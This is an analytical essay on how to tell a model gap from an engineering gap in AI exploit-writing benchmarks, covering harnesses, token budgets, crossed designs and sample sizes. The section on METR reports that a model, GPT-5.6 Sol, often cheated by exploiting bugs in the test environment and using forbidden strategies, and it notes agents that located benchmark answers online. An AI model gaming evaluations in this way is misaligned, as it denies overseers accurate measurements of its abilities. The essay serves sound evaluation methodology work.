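Prompt refinement helped most. It beat plain repetition because the model could use information from a failed attempt, and refinement added only one step per attempt. Longer attempts helped less than they might have because the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

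The 40% gain comes from comparing one attempt by the original agent with several by the improved one. That comparison is fair if the target resets after each failure, as a program on the attacker's own computer does, but not if the target is a live system that locks an account or alerts its owner, where the attacker may get only one chance. Wei and colleagues measured single-attempt gains separately for such targets and found that the remaining improvements were more expensive to develop.

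Five passes of self-training on just 33 successful attempts improved the model's results on new puzzles. After ten passes, it did better on its first try at the practice puzzles, but its answers became more alike, so extra tries helped less.

The gains also diminished with each extra try. Wei and colleagues cite a formula that often describes repeated attempts, which can be written with positive constants *a* and *b*:

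share solved after k tries ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

If the model solves 58% on the first try, *a* is about 0.54. With *b* set to 0.5 for illustration, it would solve 76% after four tries and 87% after sixteen. The first three extra tries would add 18 points and the next twelve only 11.

More attempts and longer runs also helped on Cybench and on puzzles from a New York University competition. None of these tests required the model to exploit a large, current program like Chrome. The study did not include a stronger model, so it shows how much engineering can raise a score but not how much of a gap between models it can close.

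### Measuring engineering in training compute

A gain of eight puzzles is hard to compare with a gain of nine V8 bugs. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the engineering. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with better tools as an unassisted model trained with compute C′, then:

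compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

A gain of 5 means that the tools improve the result on that test as much as five times the training compute would. Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to published results for tools, prompts, agent harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and extra training on better data. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Any retraining typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but some techniques raised the cost of producing each answer, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

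The gain depends heavily on the test. Instruction training was worth a factor of more than 3,900 on instruction-following tests and nothing on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower limits from cases where a small improved model beat a larger one. They trust the overall pattern more than any single estimate.

Applying the measure to exploits would require scores from a series of similar models trained with known amounts of compute. Without those, nobody can say how much extra training compute would match GPT-5.5's gains from Codex CLI and coaching. Even if the answer were a large multiple, engineering wouldn't necessarily have closed the gap. If ten times as much compute raised an exploit score only slightly, an equally slight gain from better tools would count as a tenfold increase in compute.

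### Do the gains shrink as tasks get harder?

On ExploitBench, Codex CLI and coaching closed 86% of the gap for control inside the sandbox but 11% for ACE. The small models in AISLE's tests also did well on the easy flaw and poorly on the subtle one.

In Anthropic's tests on about a thousand open-source projects, however, the difference between models grew as the task got harder. Each model ran once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also reached the top tier, complete control over what the program executes next, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did.

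This pattern can arise even if engineering helps equally at every step. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, and the attempt fails if any step fails. Suppose also that the stronger model has a 95% chance of completing each step, and that better tools raise the weaker model's chance from 70% to 80%.

| | One step | Ten steps, one try each | Ten steps, up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 95% | 60% | 99.9% |
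| Weaker model | 70% | 3% | 76% |
| Weaker model with better tools | 80% | 11% | 92% |

The tools close 40% of the gap on a single step but only 14% on the whole exploit. They nearly quadruple the weaker model's chance of completing a full exploit, but it still succeeds far less often than the stronger model.

The last column is much more encouraging for engineering. If the weaker model can check each step and retry it up to twice, it completes the exploit 76% of the time, even without better tools. Pedhapati similarly calls exploit development largely a search problem. An agent can confirm each intermediate result and build on it, so it doesn't have to write the whole exploit at once.

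But the calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. Opus 4.6 and Sol Medium kept returning to approaches that had already failed, and Wei and colleagues' agent repeated the same command. If a model fails a step for the same reason every time, extra tries add cost without making success more likely. Prompt refinement and Pedhapati's interventions both changed what the model tried next, which would explain why refinement worked better than plain repetition and why the interventions helped Opus 4.6 so much.

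The best engineering for a weaker model probably makes its attempts more varied and keeps a record of its failures. A harness can do some of this automatically, but it can't easily supply an idea the model never has, and Pedhapati often had to provide specific direction himself. Neither Hacktron report tests whether a team could build his judgement into software for Opus 4.6.

### Does the same engineering help the stronger model?

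Harnesses and expert help often improve stronger models too. Davidson and colleagues found that many improvements work only once a model is large enough, and that asking a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more. Sol Ultra's use of sub-agents fits that pattern. On ExploitBench, coaching also helped Mythos Preview escape V8's sandbox on 29 bugs, up from 22.

Anthropic's search for new flaws with Mythos Preview also used some simple engineering. Carlini and colleagues had the model rank files by how likely they were to contain bugs, ran separate copies on different files, and used another copy to check the reports. Fort argues that this resembles AISLE's own system. If he is right, both companies' results came from a model with a harness, so comparing them doesn't compare a model alone with a model in a harness.

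Opus 4.6 could still catch up on the Firefox test because scores can't exceed 100%. Mythos Preview succeeds about 72% of the time, so it could gain at most about 28 points, while Opus 4.6 could gain more than 98. A good harness for Opus 4.6 might therefore close much of the gap, even if it would help Mythos Preview just as much on a harder target. Nobody has reported giving Mythos Preview 20 hours of Pedhapati's guidance on the flaws it couldn't exploit alone.

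## Measurements that would separate a model gap from an engineering gap

To separate a model gap from an engineering gap, testers would have to run Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the same harnesses, at several budgets and after equal tuning, on a few hundred flaws that neither model could have read about. Evaluators have tried most of these steps separately, often on tasks other than exploits, but nobody has published a comparison of the two models that combines them. The runs would have cost roughly half a million dollars at May 2026 prices.

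### Run every model in every harness

Showing whether a harness suits one model better than the other requires at least two models and two harnesses. The scores here are invented.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Gain from harness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Model B | 40 | 62 | 22 |
| A's lead | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The model effect is A's 14-point lead averaged over the two harnesses, and the harness effect is the 16 points that harness 2 adds averaged over the two models. The 12 in the corner is the interaction, which is how much A's lead changes when both models switch harness. If it were zero, A's lead would be the same in both harnesses, however much the choice of harness raised both scores. A leads by 8 points when each model uses its best harness.

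A comparison that fills only two of the four cells can rank the models in the wrong order. If A's score came from harness 1 and B's from harness 2, B would seem to lead by two points, even though A leads in both. ExploitGym has this weakness because each model ran only in its maker's CLI. ExploitBench fills all four cells for plain and coached runs, but only GPT-5.5 ran in Codex CLI.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) compared nine models on nine benchmarks, using more than one harness for several of the benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites, Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so testing only with BrowserUse would have favoured Claude.

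Harnesses written for one benchmark also tended to beat a general-purpose one. They won 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing research results and 11 of 12 on a test of repairing software. A crossed exploit test should therefore include a harness built for exploit work, which neither ExploitBench nor ExploitGym had.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a larger set of results from the same leaderboard. It estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences rather than test conditions. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves, with the lowest value on Online Mind2Web. A leaderboard can therefore rank these pairs very well and still be a poor guide to which model is better. The estimates for models are rough because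 each benchmark had only two or three harnesses.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) came closer to a full cross of models and harnesses, testing five models in three harnesses on general research questions. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed between its best and worst harness by 28 points if runs affected by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 points if they count as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy differed by only 6 points, so the choice of harness could easily change the gap between the two models.

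Starace predicted that harnesses would matter less to stronger models, but on the harder questions they mattered more to Anthropic's stronger models. This is some evidence against Pedhapati's similar impression. But Starace switched off the models' reasoning, and the simplest harness had different tools from the other two, so part of the 28 points may come from the tools. The study also didn't test exploits, and Kapoor and colleagues included no cybersecurity benchmark among their nine.

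### Plot the score against the budget

A single score can't show whether a larger budget would help the trailing model catch up. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. If that holds for two models, A and B, the gap between them is:

gap = (a_A − a_B) + (b_A − b_B) × log₂(budget)

Here *a* is a model's score at one unit of budget, such as a million tokens, and *b* is the number of points it gains with each doubling of the budget.

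If the second-place model gains more than the leader from each doubling of the budget, their curves eventually meet, and budget explains the lead. If the leader gains more, the curves diverge, and a test with a low budget limit understates the gap between the models.

Parallel curves are easy to misread because the weaker model can reach the stronger one's earlier score without narrowing the gap at equal token budgets. Suppose A scores 50% and B scores 40% at 10 million tokens, and both gain five points per doubling. B reaches 50% at 40 million tokens, but A scores 60% at that budget, so the gap remains ten points. An attacker using B could still match A's original score with four times the tokens.

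AISI and Irregular looked for these patterns by giving older and newer models much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. Newer models gained more from the extra budget, so the curves diverged, as they did for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. About 8% of AISI's tasks were first solved at between 10 and 50 million tokens.

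How far the models diverge as the token budget grows depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. When the budget rose from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, that length went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model and from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models. The difference between them grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio grew only from 3 to 3.5, so the curves are nearly parallel on a log scale. However, AISI's trend over the past year's models is about 60% steeper at the higher budget, so across a year of releases the divergence is considerable by either measure.

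Curves can also meet because a model has no room to improve with a bigger budget, as with Mythos Preview on AISI's six longest short-form tasks. No model finished the 32-step attack on The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million and counted only completed attacks would have shown every model tied at zero.

AISI ran that range at up to 100 million tokens. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16, and that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. GPT-5.5 hadn't levelled off either, according to The Decoder, so 100 million tokens is too few to show where these curves level off. For some of the older models, the results at higher token counts come from only five runs.

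In its long-running series, AISI uses a simple harness and caps tests at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap recent models succeed too often for it to estimate the length of task they can handle. This setup makes models comparable over the years, but it's a bad way to find out whether the second-best model could catch up.

Testers can produce much of a budget curve without extra runs by running each attempt once at the highest budget and then working out which attempts would have succeeded under lower limits, as in *Beyond Success Rate*. However, an agent may pace itself to the budget it is given, as Mythos Preview perhaps did in its six-hour runs on ExploitGym. Testers can check for this by repeating some attempts with a real lower limit.

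Evaluators also have to decide whether to spend the token budget on one long attempt or several short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but beyond a certain length, starting over gained more per token than continuing. That length may differ between models, so each model should get whichever division of the budget suits it.

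### Give both models the same tuning

If a team spends a month on model A's harness and an afternoon on model B's, the gap in scores partly reflects that difference in effort. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and did less tuning for the others. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had an extra file of standing instructions that GPT-5.5 lacked.

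METR (2026) tested whether its general-purpose harnesses put models at a disadvantage. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex CLI on long software tasks, then compared the results with those from its own harnesses. When METR resampled the tasks many times, Claude Code beat METR's harnesses in 50.7% of the samples and Codex CLI beat them in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

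METR's checks are as useful as its result, because without such checks a tester could easily mistake a broken harness for a weak model. METR read the transcripts of tasks on which a vendor CLI did much worse and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces. It also suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens, so it quadrupled the budget to 32 million and got almost the same result.

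METR's comparison still doesn't cross models with CLIs, because neither model ran in the other company's CLI. METR also thought that prompts against giving up early might moderately improve the results. The coaching messages on ExploitBench did that for GPT-5.5, so engineering can probably do better than a vendor CLI with default settings.

For an exploit test, the two tuning teams should have the same number of engineer-hours and the same token allowance, and should publish a log of what they tried. Equal hours may still give unequal results if the engineers know one model better. The log helps here because it would show whether each model's score was still rising when time ran out.

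The teams should also tune on one set of flaws and score on another. Kapoor and colleagues discarded all their results from one harness after discovering that it contained examples from the benchmark. Even without a leak, picking the best of many variants inflates a score. If a model's score varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of four points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good harnesses will score about six points above their average.

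### How many tasks?

Suppose two models disagree on a fraction *d* of *n* tasks, meaning that only one of them solves the task. In a paired test at the usual 5% level, the smallest lead that testers would detect 80% of the time is about:

smallest detectable lead ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d ÷ n)

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5% threshold, and 0.84, from the 80% chance of detection. With 41 tasks, as on ExploitBench, and disagreement on 30% of them, the smallest detectable gap is 2.80 × √(0.30 ÷ 41) = 0.24, or 24 points. The leader would have to win about 11 of the 12 tasks on which the models disagree.

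| Number of tasks | Smallest detectable lead at 30% disagreement |
|---|---|
| 41 | 24 points |
| 100 | 15 points |
| 235 | 10 points |
| 898 | 5 points |
| 1,507 | 4 points |

Testing 41 bugs was enough to detect Mythos Preview's lead of 18 bugs (44 percentage points) in arbitrary code execution, but not to measure how much of its lead on the easier tiers remained after tooling. With coaching, Mythos Preview gained control inside the sandbox on 37 bugs, and GPT-5.5, coached in Codex CLI, did so on 32. Even if Mythos Preview succeeded on every bug that GPT-5.5 did, the five-bug difference would have a p-value of 0.06. The tooling may have removed that lead completely or left a fair part of it.

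Measuring how much the lead changes between two harnesses takes more tasks than measuring the lead in one. If the leads in the two harnesses vary independently from task to task, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.4 times that of either lead. With 41 tasks, testers could reliably detect only a change of 34 points or more. They would need about 470 tasks to detect a change of 10 points.

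Repeating the runs helps less than adding tasks. If half of the 30% disagreement is luck, five runs per task would reduce the smallest detectable lead on 41 tasks from 24 points to 19, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 17. The remaining uncertainty comes from which 41 flaws were tested.

More tasks, in turn, can't make up for too few harnesses. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, reliability with unlimited tasks approaches:

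V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(match) ÷ number of harnesses]

V(model) is the variation between models when their scores are averaged over harnesses, and V(match) is the variation in how well particular models suit particular harnesses. If the two are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.67 with two harnesses or 0.86 with six. On Online Mind2Web, using unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

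This limit applies to claims about how models compare across harnesses in general. An attacker would use the best harness available, and a careful tester estimating the residual gap would do the same. Three or four good harnesses are more useful for that estimate than a dozen ordinary ones.

### New flaws and a rule for cheating

The comparison should use flaws that became public after the later of the two models' training cutoffs, such as the V8 flaws from June to August 2026 that OpenAI used to test its own models. If one model's training data described a flaw, neither a better harness nor a bigger budget would remove that advantage.

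New flaws are scarce. OpenAI's set contains 20 flaws from about three months, and at that rate it would take nearly three years to collect 235 from V8 alone. The testers would have to collect flaws from many programs, which would also make the result more general. They would also need someone to confirm that each flaw is exploitable, because otherwise the maximum score would be unknown.

Deciding in advance what counts as cheating can matter even more than the choice of flaws. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon is an example. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. Sol did this often enough to change its estimated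 time horizon by a factor of more than 20.

| How METR treated attempts with cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved those tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available.

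Counting cheating as success can also change the order of models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard estimate puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Counting Sol's cheating as success would give it 270 hours, far ahead of Opus 4.6's standard estimate, but that comparison would be fair only if METR also counted the other models' cheating as success.

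Cheating is harder to define on an exploit benchmark because the task itself involves breaking rules. It would help to record separately whether the model exploited the intended flaw, exploited another flaw in the same program, or attacked the test system. ExploitGym's two counts show how much exploits of other flaws can change a lead. An attack on the test system should count as a failure, and the testers should fix the weakness that allowed it and rerun the attempt.

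METR believes that the prompt and the wording of a task also affect how often models cheat. Both models should therefore get the same explicit rules, and someone should read the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their transcripts and found eight cases in which an agent had located the answers online.

### Cost, access and harnesses built for one model

The most obvious objection is cost. With 235 flaws, three harnesses and three runs of each combination, each model would need 2,115 runs. At the average price of a plain run on ExploitBench, $204 for Mythos Preview and $51 for GPT-5.5, testing both models would cost about $540,000 before any tuning or longer attempts, which is prohibitive for an academic group. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because running it would have cost about $20,000, and the most expensive model is often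 the one whose lead is in question.

Half a million dollars is not much for a company or government deciding on a release. Runs can also cost less than that implies, since AISI's attempts at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testers could also choose more varied tasks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. By the same reasoning, if the question is about exploit writing in general, testers would learn more from 235 flaws in many kinds of software than from 235 in V8.

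Access is a harder problem because outsiders can't run a restricted model without its maker's help. The maker could run the tests and return the transcripts for checking, as Anthropic apparently did for ExploitBench, but then it would also control the tuning. A better choice is an evaluator with access to both companies' models. AISI has tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same ranges, and METR had access to a "railfree" version of Sol, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

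Such access can come with conditions. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about Sol before publication. METR did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked any that depended on confidential information. An agreement to compare rival companies' models should give neither company that power, since one of them will dislike the result.

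The third objection is that crossing vendor CLIs is unfair, because Claude Code suits Claude and Codex CLI suits GPT. Lee and Brumley gave this as one reason for not crossing them. It would be a good objection to a ranking based on one vendor's CLI or on an average over both. But the crossed design is meant to measure this mismatch, and the residual gap compares each model in the harness where it did best, so a poor result in the rival's CLI doesn't count against a model.

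A model also may not do best in its maker's CLI. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in a simple loop called ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate each action. METR hadn't tuned either harness for a particular company's models. Only a crossed test would reveal a similar difference on exploits.

### Which results would count for each explanation

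The testers should write down their criteria before the first run, because they could otherwise make almost any result fit the explanation they favour. Starace published his predictions in advance, and two of the four failed. He also reported his departures from the plan, such as switching off reasoning, so readers can judge how much they matter.

For a lead of A over B, the criteria could look like this.

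| Explanation | Result that would count for it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The lead shrinks to about zero when the testers repeat the original set-up with enough tasks to detect it |
| Scoring artefact | The lead mostly disappears when they regrade the same attempts under another rule chosen in advance |
| Engineering gap | The 95% interval for the residual gap lies entirely below half the original gap |
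| Model gap | The 95% interval for the residual gap lies entirely above half the original gap, on flaws new to both models |

The testers should check the explanations in this order. The threshold of one half is a judgement, and someone deciding whether to keep a model restricted might choose a lower one, because even a quarter of a large lead could be dangerous.

An interval that includes the halfway point would not settle the question, and the testers would need more flaws. If the original gap is 20 points, they have to distinguish a remaining gap of 20 points from one of 10, which again takes about 235 tasks at 30% disagreement.

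If A's score is near the maximum, a small remaining gap shouldn't count as evidence that engineering closed the gap. If B's curve is still rising faster than A's at the highest budget tested, the testers should report a model gap only up to that budget. Tokens may cost far less a year later, and attackers may then be able to afford budgets that most of them couldn't before.
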